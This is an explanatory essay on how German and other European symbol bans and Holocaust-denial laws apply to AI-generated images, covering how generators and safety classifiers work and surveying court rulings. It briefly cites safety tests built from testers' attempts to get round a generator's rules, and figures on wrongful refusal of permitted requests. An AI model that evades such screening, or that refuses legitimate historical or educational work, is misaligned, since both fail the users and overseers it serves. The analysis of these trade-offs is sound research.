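# Extremist symbols, Holocaust-denial laws and AI-generated images

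## What the laws forbid and how images are generated and screened

Germany and several other European countries make it a crime to display the Nazi party's emblem in public, and a number of countries also punish Holocaust denial. The United States protects most of the same expression. Image generators, models that produce a picture from a written request, an example picture or both, have users under all of these laws. The companies and groups that build these generators or offer them to the public ("providers" below) therefore have to decide what a generator will draw and for whom.

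Whether it is legal to share an AI-generated picture of a 1930s rally with swastika flags depends on the country and the purpose. A user who posts it on a public page in Germany for no particular purpose may well commit an offence, while the same post in the United States is almost always protected speech. A history teacher can print the picture on a worksheet in either country, because the social-adequacy clause in German law exempts teaching, art, research, reporting and similar purposes.

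The hooked cross on the flags also has a much older use as a sacred sign for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains. Below, "religious swastika" means their sign, and "Nazi swastika" means the emblem of the Nazi party and state, called the Hakenkreuz in German.

### A ban on a sign and a ban on a claim

A *symbol ban* punishes displaying or distributing the signs of listed or prohibited organisations. Germany's ban, section 86a of the criminal code, developed around the organisations of the Nazi dictatorship and their successors, according to Verfassungsblog's *Signs and Symbols* (2023). "Sign" covers slogans and salutes as well as flags and runes. Prosecutors need not show that the accused approved of Nazism. The offence aims to suppress the use of the signs as such, more or less whatever the user meant, though there are exceptions, according to *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025),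 a briefing from the German parliament's research service.

A *memory law* governs statements about historical events. Those relevant to images punish denying the Holocaust or trivialising it, which means playing down the extent or wrong of the genocide without denying that it happened. Germany also has a rule of this kind, in a separate section of its code. The rule forbids a claim, which someone can make in a sentence, a chart, a cartoon or a fabricated photograph, so nobody can list the forbidden forms as one can list flags.

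A picture can therefore break one of these laws and not the other. A symbol ban can cover a poster that shows only a Nazi swastika, but a memory law can't, because the poster makes no claim about history. A fabricated photograph of Auschwitz as a cheerful holiday camp, posted as proof that nobody died there, may contain no emblem, in which case only the memory law can apply. If the photograph also shows a Nazi flag over the gate, both can apply. Neither applies to a religious swastika drawn in coloured powder on a doorstep or, ordinarily, to the rally picture on the teacher's worksheet.

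Realism matters more under memory laws, such as those against Holocaust denial, than under symbol bans, because even a clumsy drawing of the Nazi swastika is still the banned symbol. A fabricated photograph persuades people about the past largely because they take it for a real record, and image generators have become better at producing such photographs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document, warns that without safeguards the model's added realism could allow more convincing fakes of real people, places or events.

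### How an image generator produces a picture

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3, one of its earlier models, on images and captions, some publicly available and some licensed, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). DALL·E 3 is a *diffusion model*, which is trained to predict the noise added to a picture. The training program adds random noise to each picture and gives the model the noisy version with the caption. The noisy picture is $x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $a_t$ runs from nearly 1 (hardly any noise) down to nearly 0 (almost nothing but noise). Training adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the true $\varepsilon$ over a vast number of pictures and every level of noise.

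To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. At each step, the model uses the user's words to predict which part of the image is noise, and the program removes a little of that noise. After tens of steps, a picture remains.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator built into ChatGPT in March 2025 as *autoregressive*. This means that it builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each one from the request and the pieces already in place, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. A later version added a mode that can reason about a request and search the web before generating an image, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

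These systems normally generate images from learned associations between words and visual patterns rather than fetching stored photographs. If photographs of Nazi rallies in the training data usually contained swastika flags, a request for a Nuremberg rally can produce those flags even if the user never mentioned them. A generator can also leave the symbol out. GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race* describes a test of earlier models in which Midjourney readily drew German soldiers from different wars, but no swastikas appeared. Such a test can't show the cause, because the provider may have filtered the training pictures, altered the request before it reached the model, or checked the finished image.

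### How a classifier reaches a decision

Automatic screening of a picture usually begins with a *vision encoder*, the part of a model that turns the picture into a list of numbers used in later decisions. Engineers commonly train one on captioned pictures. They run the pictures through the encoder and the captions through a companion text encoder, and adjust both until each picture's list is close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. The resulting numbers roughly reflect what people tend to mention when they describe pictures, so two photographs of flag-lined streets get similar lists even if almost none of their pixels match.

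Image encoders lose detail when they compress a picture into numbers. Many first shrink the picture to a few hundred pixels a side, and a badge on a collar may leave almost no trace in the output. Later stages cannot recover the badge from those numbers alone.

A *hate-symbol classifier* takes the list and produces a score for the presence of a hateful sign. In the simplest version it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1; it learns the weights from pictures that people have already labelled. The score by itself blocks nothing. Somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, and decide that pictures at or above it get blocked or go to a human reviewer. (A score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance, either, unless someone has checked the scores against a large set of known cases.)

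Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to prefer. For example, OpenAI has a classifier that judges whether an uploaded photograph shows a child, and the company tuned it to label doubtful cases "child". In testing, the classifier identified 97% of the photographs of children, but about a fifth of the pictures it labelled "child" were something else.

Some newer screening systems replace the fixed-category classifier with a model that judges a picture against a written policy. One example is the monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI trained to reason about both its content policies and the intent behind a request. The monitor checks the request, any picture the user supplies and the finished image.

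### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a harmless picture that the classifier flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 pictures, 100 of which break whatever rule applies. The counts below are invented to show how one type of error rises as the other falls.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 90 | 70 |
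| Harmful, let through (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 198 | 40 |
| Harmless, let through | 9,702 | 9,860 |

Raising the threshold removes four fifths of the false positives but triples the false negatives. The lower threshold flags only 2% of the harmless pictures, but 198 of the 288 pictures it blocks are harmless, because harmless pictures are so much more common. Those 198 may not be a representative sample of harmless pictures. They might nearly all be wedding invitations with a religious swastika, in which case the people who send them would be almost completely blocked, even though the average is only 2%.

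In OpenAI's tests of its 2025 image generator, stricter screening blocked more forbidden images but also refused more permitted requests. The tests used 1,266 conversations about violent, abusive or hateful imagery, drawn from human testers' attempts to get round the system's rules. With filters on the request and the finished picture, the system scored 0.914 for avoiding forbidden output and 0.917 for not refusing permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first score rose to 0.952 and the second fell to 0.795. These cases were deliberately difficult. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, across all subjects, wrongful refusals stayed below 1% whether or not the chat model could refuse. The error rate for swastikas can't be worked out from these results because the 1,266 conversations cover violence and abuse as well as hate.

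Published figures often cover only one of the two errors, showing a forbidden picture or refusing a permitted request. OpenAI reports that for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a forbidden picture reached the user in 0.00% of the test prompts on extremism, against 2.56% for the previous model. The percentages reported for extremism fit a test of as few as 39 prompts (one in 39 is 2.56%). If there were 39 prompts, the improvement is a single picture, and zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. OpenAI also states that none of the differences it found in how often the models showed unsafe pictures is statistically significant. It gives no matching figure for permitted requests that the system refused.

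A single rate of agreement with human judgement is also hard to interpret. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, and the researchers compared three automatic checkers with the agreed labels. The checkers matched the labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. But if nine in ten images in a set are safe, a checker that never blocks anything scores 90%. Judging a checker therefore requires knowing separately how often it blocks safe images and how often it lets unsafe ones through.

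Image detectors seem to be weak at recognizing hateful symbols. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for auditing training data, gave the detection of hateful symbols and memes as an example of something not yet technically feasible. Detectors exist now, but *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that several of them averaged only 0.304 accuracy on hate symbols shown in plain view. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), most of the existing models tested score between 24 and 30 out of 100 on hateful images. The researchers' own system scores 50.6 on hateful images and 89 on sexual ones. The models with a stated size are small, so these figures may well understate what a large provider can run today, but model size less easily explains the gap between hateful and sexual images.

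### What the detector doesn't receive

Whether a picture counts as "harmful", as in the table above, depends on the rule applied to it. Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 image pairs under five policies. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. A language model wrote the policies, and the extreme ones are deliberately odd (one forbids pictures of a kiss), so the range doesn't measure how far real countries differ. The results do show that a block can be called a false positive only under a specified policy. Blocking a picture of a rally can be correct for a public page in Germany and a mistake for the same page in the United States.

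Detectors apply quite different rules to hateful content. The "hate" category in *SafeVision* (2025) lists the swastika as an example, alongside SS runes and the Confederate flag, so it works something like a legal symbol ban without the exceptions. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a policy that permits educational material on discrimination and discussion of historical events involving hate. OpenAI's rule for its 2025 image generator is more permissive and allows hateful symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral setting, as long as the picture doesn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at the company, defended the rule in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, arguing that swastikas also appear in educational and cultural contexts and that a complete ban could erase worthwhile discussion. German law, by contrast, makes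 neutral display an offence unless an exception covers it.

Whatever the default, the exceptions depend on use, purpose and audience, while a detector receives only the image and perhaps the words of the request. A classifier could plausibly learn to recognise some of what courts look for. German courts, for instance, accept a swastika in a picture that any viewer would immediately see as hostile to Nazism, such as one of a boot crushing the symbol. But if a teacher's worksheet and a Nazi sympathiser's poster use the same image, the pixels don't show which use is intended.

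A stated purpose in the request, such as "for a Year 9 history lesson" or "for our recruitment flyer", is useful evidence for a monitor that considers intent. But the monitor can't verify it, and a user who wants a recruitment flyer can claim the image is for a history lesson. A symbol ban such as Germany's also punishes what someone does with a picture in public, while the provider has to decide whether to release the picture before the user has done anything with it.

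## Germany's ban on the symbols of unconstitutional organisations

Section 86a of the German criminal code makes it an offence to distribute the symbols of certain organisations in Germany, or to use them in public, at a meeting or in content one distributes. It also covers making or stocking such content for distribution. The official translation on Gesetze im Internet, a government website for federal statutes, titles the section "Use of symbols of unconstitutional and terrorist organisations".

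*Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen* (Trips-Hebert, 2021), a survey of the case law for the German parliament, cites 15,275 propaganda offences in 2020, about a third of all politically motivated crime that year. The count combines offences under section 86a with those under section 86, which deals with propaganda material.

Lawyers class section 86a as an offence of *abstract danger*, like drunk driving, which is an offence even on an empty road. Prosecutors therefore needn't prove approval of Nazism, or that a picture won anyone over to it. The courts define the offence this broadly to stop the banned organisations from reviving, and to keep observers at home and abroad from concluding that Germany tolerates such movements. They also worry that if jokes and decoration made the Nazi swastika an ordinary sight again, committed Nazis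 could display it without risk. This worry explains much of what looks harsh in the case law, because even a harmless use can weaken the taboo.

### How the ban grew

The ban began as a rule about public meetings in the Assembly Act of 1953, which made it an offence to show the symbols of former Nazi organisations. In 1960 parliament moved the ban into the criminal code as section 96a. In 1968 it replaced that provision with section 86a, which also made it an offence to distribute the symbols and tied the offence to the bans on parties and associations. Section 86a therefore covers the symbols of communist and Islamist organisations as well as Nazi ones.

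In 1985 parliament widened the offence to include making, stocking or importing the symbols. Neo-Nazis adapted by using slightly altered emblems, so in 1994 parliament extended the ban to any sign "confusingly similar" to a banned symbol.

Two further changes took effect in 2021. In January the word "writings" became "content", because the government thought such material now spread mainly online rather than on paper. In September parliament extended the ban to the symbols of terrorist organisations on a European Union list.

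### Whose symbols count

A sign is illegal under section 86a only if it stands for a particular organisation and that organisation belongs to one of the groups listed in the statute. A hateful meaning alone therefore doesn't make a sign illegal under the section.

Former Nazi organisations are the best-known group covered by the ban: the party, the SA (its paramilitary wing), the SS, the Hitler Youth and the other branches and affiliates. The Wehrmacht, the armed forces of the Nazi state, isn't among them. The uniform alone therefore doesn't make a picture of a Wehrmacht soldier an offence, but a swastika on the uniform is still a banned symbol.

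The statute also covers parties that the Federal Constitutional Court has declared unconstitutional. By 2021 there were only two, the Socialist Reich Party (1952) and the Communist Party of Germany (1956), and two attempts to ban the far-right NPD had failed. Associations are easier to ban because the executive can do it without the Constitutional Court. The banned associations are more varied and include the German division of the neo-Nazi network Blood & Honour, the Kurdish PKK and Islamic State.

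For terrorist organisations, parliament referred to the EU sanctions list of February 2021, which includes Hamas. The EU had already replaced that list by the time the German amendment took effect. Trips-Hebert explains that the reference is fixed, so section 86a doesn't automatically cover organisations that the EU adds later.

Whether an image seems extremist is a poor guide to whether section 86a forbids it. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, killed people in West Germany for decades, but its emblem falls outside the section because other provisions deal with terrorist groups that are neither banned associations nor on the EU list. Those provisions punish recruitment, and in 1995 a Bavarian court decided that wearing the emblem on a T-shirt to provoke people was not recruitment.

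### What counts as a symbol

Under the ban, a symbol is any visible or audible sign that an organisation used to advertise its political aims. The statute lists flags, uniforms, slogans and salutes, and the courts have also included songs and faces. Hitler's head counts on its own because the Nazi party and state reproduced his portrait in huge numbers as an emblem. A Munich court applied the ban to tourist postcards that combined his portrait with views of the Obersalzberg, his mountain retreat. A filter that detects only swastikas and runes would miss such a postcard.

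The examples below come from Trips-Hebert's survey.

| The picture shows | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler's head | Yes | The party and state used the portrait as an emblem |
| Rudolf Hess or Joseph Goebbels | No | Their portraits did not have that role |
| Heinrich Himmler in SS uniform | Yes | In that uniform he stands for the SS |
| A skull in the SS's own design | Yes | It was an SS emblem |
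| The Odal rune | Depends on context | Nazi organisations used it, but it also appears in town arms and on modern German army uniforms |
| The hammer and sickle | Only as the emblem of the banned German party | Communist parties all over the world use it |
| The numbers 18 and 88 | No | They stand in for words ("Adolf Hitler", "Heil Hitler") and reproduce no symbol |

A fragment can be enough. Trips-Hebert cites a Dresden case of 2010 about a T-shirt whose print matched the top third of the swastika flag. Translation, on the other hand, takes a slogan outside the ban. The Hitler Youth's motto "Blut und Ehre" is a banned symbol, but the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held in 2009 that the English "Blood and Honour" is not. (The logo of the banned Blood & Honour division is a symbol in its own right, with its Gothic lettering and a three-armed sign in place of the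 ampersand.)

### Signs that look confusingly similar

The leading decision on lookalikes, by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2002), concerned a cloth badge. A man had visited a fair for weapons and collectors' items wearing a black triangle on his left sleeve, with a gold border and the word "Schlesien" (Silesia) in Gothic script. Members of the Hitler Youth had worn a triangle of the same shape and size in the same place, bearing the name of their own district. Collectors call this badge a Gau triangle, after the Nazi term for a region.

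The trial court sentenced the defendant to three months in prison. The regional court acquitted him, reasoning that an ordinary person no longer knows the Hitler Youth badge and so couldn't confuse anything with it. The appeal court in Berlin wanted to convict, but courts in Bavaria and Dresden had taken the regional court's view in other cases, so the Berlin court referred the question to a higher court.

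The BGH decided that public familiarity with the original doesn't matter. A sign is confusingly similar if it has the typical features that shape the original's appearance and thereby conveys what the original symbolised. Judges should assess the resemblance from the perspective of a viewer who has no special expertise and doesn't look very closely. This viewer doesn't need the historical or political knowledge to name the organisation.

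The court reasoned from the purpose of the ban. An obscure badge can still help like-minded people recognise one another and feel like a group, which is one way a banned organisation can revive. Foreign observers with specialist knowledge might also notice it. The court added that a symbol's fame is hard to measure and can change overnight if newspapers write about it. The decision answers a question of law, but not everyone seems to have followed it. Nearly twenty years later, Trips-Hebert still wrote that most opinion was against punishment for Gau triangles because so few people recognise them, which is hard to reconcile with the ruling.

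Sharing a few features with a banned symbol isn't enough for the ban to apply if someone who knows the original wouldn't get the impression of it. The American rock band Kiss writes the last two letters of its name as jagged strokes, rather like the double rune of the SS, and has used a redesigned logo in Germany since the 1980s. A Berlin court held in 2016 that displaying the original logo isn't an offence, because the letters differ clearly from the SS runes.

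The ban on confusingly similar signs also requires that an original existed. Some courts had convicted people for the slogan "Glory and honour of the Waffen-SS", which sounds authentic but which the Waffen-SS never used. The Federal Constitutional Court and the BGH overturned such convictions in 2005 and 2006 because there was no original for the slogan to resemble.

If an image generator draws a swastika with slightly uneven arms, the similarity rule will almost certainly still apply. But section 86a doesn't apply if the generator invents an eagle-and-lightning-bolt badge that no banned organisation ever used, however much the picture looks like Nazi propaganda.

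### Public use, intent and penalty

To "use" a symbol means to make it visible or audible in any way. A single use is enough for an offence, even if it is meant as a joke. In one case that reached the Federal Constitutional Court, police had ordered a man to move on because he was drinking, and he answered with a Hitler salute and "Jawohl, zu Befehl, Heil Hitler". The gesture still counted as an offence, although the sarcasm was presumably clear to everyone present.

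The use of a symbol is public if an indefinite number of people could see it, even if nobody does. Courts have found no public use in a ring worn inconspicuously, in Hitler portraits in a private stairwell, or in a salute in a school fitness room that nobody could see into from outside. Posts on social media easily meet the test. In a 2023 Bavarian case, the defendant argued that a picture shared on Twitter had gone only to about 13,000 followers. The court rejected this argument because the followers were not connected by personal relationships and were far too numerous for anyone to keep track of.

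By the same reasoning, a picture that stays in one person's private conversation with an image generator is hardly in public use. The same probably goes for a picture sent to a few relatives. (If its owner means to distribute it later, the rule on making and stocking may apply.)

The accused must also act with intent, but it is enough to realise that a sign may belong to a banned organisation and go ahead anyway. Someone who knows what the sign is but wrongly believes that the law permits this use can still be convicted if they could have avoided the mistake by thinking or asking, though the court may reduce the sentence.

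Violating the ban is punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine. A court can leave a minor offender unpunished. Someone sentenced to six months or more in prison may lose the right to vote or hold public office for up to five years.

### Opposition that is obvious at first sight

Taken literally, the section would punish an anti-fascist for wearing a crossed-out swastika. Some German courts accepted this result until the BGH rejected it on 15 March 2007. The case concerned a business that sold goods for the punk scene showing swastikas crossed out, trampled under a boot or thrown into a bin. The BGH reasoned that the statute's wording was too broad for its purpose and that judges had to read it more narrowly. A picture falls outside the offence if its content clearly and unmistakably expresses opposition to the organisation and its ideology.

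According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, a viewer must see the opposition immediately and without any doubt, so even highly probable opposition isn't enough. Some legal commentators conclude that irony and elaborate metaphors may fail this test because they take a moment to understand.

Two Bavarian cases show how strict this can be. In 2022 the state's highest criminal court, the BayObLG, considered a caricature of an apparently Israeli soldier whose mirror image wore a swastika armband. The comparison was presumably meant as an accusation, which makes little sense unless Nazism is evil. But the court ruled against the defendant. The judges said the picture was designed to make people reflect for a while, so its opposition to Nazism couldn't be obvious at first sight.

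The following year the same court ruled on a drawing of a woman in a blue dress with the EU flag on the front. The wind lifts the dress and reveals a red lining with a swastika in a white circle. A member of the far-right party AfD had found the drawing on Twitter and shared it with a comment about looking forward to the "shitstorm". He said it portrayed the EU as Nazi-friendly for supporting Ukraine. BayObLG's *Strafbarkeit nach § 86a StGB wegen Verwendens einer ein Hakenkreuz enthaltenden Karikatur* (2023) rejects this defence. The judges thought the supposed message too far-fetched for anyone to spot immediately. They added that even if the drawing was satire, it didn't make the man's own opposition to Nazism clear. The first court had convicted him but imposed no punishment. After the prosecution appealed, the regional court fined him 50 daily rates of €15, or €750 in total, and the BayObLG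 let that stand.

A regional court in Kiel had been more lenient in 2018. The picture in that case had an equals sign between the emblems of the SA and Antifa, the left-wing anti-fascist movement. The headline said that the Nazis were back and now called themselves Antifa. The court found no offence, reasoning that somebody who insults Antifa by comparing it to the SA must also despise the SA, because otherwise the comparison wouldn't be an insult.

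That argument would seem to fit the EU dress as well, if one accepts the defendant's account of it. The text probably best explains the different results. The Kiel picture has a headline that makes the accusation explicit, whereas the dress comes with a remark about the expected outrage, and viewers have to infer the rest. The soldier in the mirror is harder to reconcile with an earlier Berlin case, in which a court in 2010 saw no offence in a placard at an anti-Israel demonstration that equated the swastika with the Star of David and added red paint running down like blood. Perhaps the difference is that the Berlin placard was cruder. If so, the test favours crude pictures over subtle ones, which is odd for a rule meant to protect freedom of expression.

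There is still a reasonable case for the strict reading. If courts accepted every claim of satire, committed Nazis could bring the swastika back into public use by claiming to be ironic. The strict test also makes the result depend less on what a defendant later says he meant. But it disadvantages people who oppose Nazism in a way that takes some thought to understand. The Kiel decision shows that courts don't always rule against such people, though a regional court's ruling carries less weight than two from the BayObLG.

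Spraying a swastika on another party's election poster is usually an offence too. The sprayer may well mean "these people are Nazis", but a passer-by can't be certain of that. Humour sometimes makes opposition to Nazism clear enough to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors in Nuremberg declined to charge an artist over golden garden gnomes giving the Hitler salute, because the figures so plainly ridiculed Nazism.

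For a provider of image generators, this exemption has one convenient property. The opposition must come from the content of the picture, so, as the BayObLG put it in 2023, the exemption in principle covers any use of that picture. It doesn't matter who posts a crossed-out swastika. (The judgment also tells courts to consider all the circumstances when they decide whether the opposition is clear, which sits a little awkwardly with this.)

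### The social-adequacy clause

Parliament wrote the other exemption into section 86(4), and section 86a(3) adopts it. It covers civic education, defence against unconstitutional activities, art, research, teaching and reporting. Under this exemption the picture can be neutral about Nazism, so a history book can print a photograph of a rally without crossing out the flags.

In 1979 the BGH refused to apply the clause to toy aeroplanes with swastikas. Real German aircraft had carried the symbol, but the toy makers were distributing it in large numbers. Trips-Hebert thinks the clause might cover a historical pageant that includes SS uniforms among costumes from many other periods. In the 1970s one local court convicted a man for wearing a lifelike Hitler costume at carnival, and legal commentators have criticised the decision.

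The defendant who shared the EU dress tried several of these purposes, and the BayObLG's answers are the most useful guide to their limits:

- Civic education means passing on knowledge that helps people form political opinions. The drawing pushed one opinion and taught nobody anything.
- Reporting means conveying facts about real events. By his own account, the man wanted to express his view of the EU's policy on Ukraine.
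- Art protects the person who makes a work and those who bring it to an audience, such as galleries, museums and publishers. He had done neither. The court could therefore leave open whether the drawing was art at all.

The last answer raises the question of whether someone who generates a picture with AI is its artist, which none of these rulings had to decide. Sharing another person's cartoon doesn't make someone its artist. A user who spends an evening rewriting prompts until a generator produces the cartoon has a better claim, but a German court might still ask how much of the creative work was theirs.

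### A barn wall and a hashtag

Since then, two cases from Bavaria have tested what counts as a symbol and how far the exemptions go. One ended in an acquittal and the other in a fine.

A court in Nuremberg fined a man €2,700 (90 daily rates of €30) for using Nazi symbols and for insult after he sprayed a huge mock postcard on the wall of a barn in the summer of 2022. It showed a figure in a black uniform and peaked cap. Half of the face was a skull, and the lower courts recognised the other half as Bavaria's head of government. Below the figure, men in what looked like Bavarian police uniforms were beating a defenceless person. The caption read "Love from Bavaria". The regional court dismissed the man's appeal.

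The regional court relied on the overall impression. The collar had the four squares of an SS major, the cap had a silver cord and a winged badge, and the skull resembled the one the SS wore. The judges concluded that together these could only represent an SS uniform. The defendant replied that he had wanted to work through police violence he had experienced. He said the figure was just "some authority figure" and the uniform was black because black suggests negative emotions.

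In *Graffiti mit satirischem Charakter* (2024), the BayObLG, Bavaria's highest court, acquitted the defendant. The wings on the cap carried the Bavarian coat of arms where the SS had a swastika. The skull lacked the crossed bones and suture lines of the SS badge, and it was part of a face instead of sitting on a cap. Only the collar squares clearly belonged to the SS, but they indicated rank and had never served as an emblem. The court accepted that the whole figure certainly reminded people of the SS, but Section 86a doesn't forbid reminding people of an organisation without using its symbols. The BGH had reached a similar result in 1973 over a two-faced head on an eagle's body, half Hitler and half a member of parliament.

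The result is different when an image contains real emblems. The BayObLG contrasted the barn wall with a montage that an appeal court in Hamm had judged in 2023. Half of the montage was a photograph of an SS officer with unmistakable Nazi symbols, and the other half showed a uniformed policeman. The Hamm court treated the symbols as banned and gave the policeman's personal rights priority over the defendant's freedom of expression.

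The BayObLG also held that artistic freedom would have protected the man with the spray can even if his figure had contained a banned symbol. A judge would have had to weigh that freedom against the danger of a Nazi revival, which a satirical warning about police violence did little to increase. For the man who shared the EU dress picture, artistic freedom was not weighed in this way because he hadn't made the picture.

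The other dispute began with the slogan "Alles für Deutschland" ("Everything for Germany"). The SA had it engraved on its daggers, though the words themselves sound harmless. In December 2023 a member of Thuringia's state parliament, who was being prosecuted over the slogan, wrote on X that calling it a Nazi slogan was absurd. A management consultant replied by posting the slogan twice as a hashtag, followed by "now more than ever" and a flexed-biceps emoji. Forty-four people clicked on the reply. More than a year later, the police searched the consultant's house, after which he deleted the reply.

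The defendant told the court that he had no sympathy for Nazism and had wanted to point out contradictions and what he saw as the undemocratic treatment of the politician. He argued that many other organisations had used the same phrase, and his lawyer pointed out that prosecutors in Halle had dropped a comparable case. LG München II's *Verwendung der Parole "Alles für Deutschland" als Kennzeichen einer ehemaligen nationalsozialistischen Organisation* (2025) upholds a fine of 100 daily rates of €30, or €3,000. The regional court accepted that he had no real closeness to Nazi ideas and that even people interested in history often don't know where the slogan comes from. But it found that he must at least have realised what the words might be, because the post he answered had a headline about "Nazi slogans" attached to it.

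On the slogan's status, the court could rely on a BGH decision of August 2025, which held that a symbol needn't belong exclusively to the banned organisation. It is enough that the organisation made the sign its own, so that it appears at least *also* as the organisation's emblem. This seems compatible with the barn-wall ruling, even though the judges there stressed that other armies wear squares on their uniforms, because the SS only used the squares to show rank, while the SA adopted its slogan as a watchword. The Odal rune remains an awkward case, since Nazi organisations did adopt it as an emblem.

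The consultant's best argument was perhaps that he was taking part in a debate about a criminal trial. LG München II agreed in principle that someone who reports on a prosecution may have to repeat the symbol. Again following the BGH, it made an exception where information is only a pretext for propaganda. The judges thought that "Now more than ever" and the biceps expressed solidarity with the politician and did not report anything. The published judgment lists a further decision by the BayObLG of 5 May 2026 but not its result, so the fine may not be final.

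### Four generated pictures

Suppose a user in Germany asks an image generator for four pictures and posts each on a public account. The elements of the offence do not depend on who or what drew the symbol. The results below are what the rulings suggest, but a court could judge a particular picture differently.

Publicly posting an AI-generated picture of a swastika flag on a plain background is an offence. The Nazi party is on the list of organisations, the flag is its symbol, and a public post counts as public use. The picture doesn't express opposition, teach or report, and on the face of it, it isn't art. The user surely knows what the flag is. A caption such as "just testing the AI" wouldn't help, because the ban also covers thoughtless or provocative use.

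**A swastika with a thick red bar across it** involves the same organisation, symbol and public use as the flag. But anyone can see at once that the picture rejects Nazism, so under the 2007 ruling it falls outside the offence, whoever posts it. If the generator instead draws the bar as a faint line behind the swastika or as a decorative ribbon, the opposition may no longer be obvious, and what the user asked for won't change that.

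An ironic montage of a politician as a Nazi may contain no banned symbol if the politician wears a black uniform with invented badges. The analysis would then stop there, as it did with the barn wall, though the politician could still complain of insult. If the generator adds a swastika armband, the symbol is clearly present and the user needs an exemption. The cases of the EU dress and the soldier in the mirror both suggest that irony won't satisfy the first-sight test. Going by the Kiel decision, a headline that states the accusation would improve the user's chances. A convincing claim to be the artist would also help.

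Intent could matter in this case too, because generators can add details that nobody requested, such as the flags in the rally pictures described earlier. A user who overlooked the tiny SS runes on the collar didn't intend to show them, unlike one who noticed them and posted the montage anyway.

A textbook scene of a street lined with Nazi flags shows banned symbols without expressing opposition to them, so the first-sight test does not exempt it. Its legality depends on the social-adequacy clause. Posting the picture on a history account with an explanation of how the regime used public space is teaching or civic education, but the exemption does not apply if the same user posts it as a moody background for a song. A history account should also tell its readers that the scene is generated. The BayObLG tied the exemption for reporting to conveying accurate facts, and a user who passes off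 an invented street as a real photograph would have a harder time claiming it.

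## Symbol bans in other European countries

A picture that breaks section 86a in Germany may be legal elsewhere in Europe, or displaying it may lead to a small fine. France and Belgium also forbid the display of Nazi symbols, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ελβετία*, a news report on Switzerland's plans for a ban. Hungary has also punished the display of communist symbols. Switzerland has no general ban yet, but its parliament is considering one.

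| | Signs covered | Act punished | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Nazi signs; signs of listed extremist groups | Using or spreading them | Depend on the context of each case | Depends on which act applies |
| Hungary (wording applied in 2003–2005) | Swastika, SS badge, arrow cross, hammer and sickle, red star | Distributing, exhibiting or using in public | Education, science, art, information about history or current events; emblems of existing states | Criminal fine |
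| Switzerland today | Nazi, racist, extremist or violence-glorifying signs | Using them for propaganda | Display without a propaganda aim is no offence | Criminal prosecution |
| Switzerland's bill | Clearly Nazi signs, including altered ones | Intentional public display, online too | Education, science, art, journalism | Fine of 200 francs |

The Hungarian wording comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vajnai v. Hungary* (2008), and Hungary's present text may differ.

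### Austria's three acts

Three Austrian laws cover extremist symbols. The Prohibition Act and the Insignia Act deal with Nazi symbols, while the Symbols Act of 2014 bans using or spreading those of other extremist groups. *Verbotene und strafrechtlich relevante Symbole in Österreich*, a leaflet by the Austrian anti-discrimination initiative fairplay, illustrates the symbols one by one. It includes a negative swastika, in which the cross is white and black bars fill the gaps.

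The leaflet covers groups with little in common politically, including Islamic State, Hamas, the Kurdish PKK, the Croatian fascist Ustasha and the Identitarian Movement Austria, a far-right group founded in 2012. Germany's section 86a would cover the Identitarian emblem only if Germany had banned the group. The leaflet lists the Turkish far-right Grey Wolves twice, for their emblem and for a hand sign in which the thumb meets the middle and ring fingers.

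Neo-Nazis sometimes replace the Hitler salute with the Kühnen salute, in which the thumb and two fingers spread to form a W for "Widerstand" (resistance). According to fairplay, only Germany bans this version. Publicly posting an AI-generated picture of a man giving this salute could therefore be an offence in Germany but legal in Austria.

The leaflet is practical guidance, and some entries are blunt. It describes the Celtic cross as a sign of white supremacy without mentioning the stone crosses in Irish churchyards. But it says the ban on the Odal rune applies only to far-right content, and it warns that legality always depends on the individual case and its context.

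### Switzerland's planned ban

Swiss prosecutors can charge someone for displaying a Nazi or other extremist symbol only if the person meant to promote the ideas behind it, according to Swissinfo's *Nazi symbols should be banned in Switzerland, says government*. Germany's section 86a does not require that intent.

Switzerland's lower house called for a ban in 2005, but the resulting proposals met broad opposition in a public consultation, according to Année politique suisse's *Verbot der öffentlichen Verwendung von nationalsozialistischen Symbolen*. An official report in December 2022 concluded that a ban was possible in principle but hard to draft. Both houses then adopted a new motion. In April 2024 the government decided to implement it in stages, starting with Nazi symbols, partly in response to a steep rise in antisemitic incidents.

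The Regierungsrat von Appenzell Ausserrhoden (2025), a Swiss cantonal government, welcomed a ban but didn't want it in a separate statute. The federal government kept the separate statute and sent its bill to parliament on 19 June 2026.

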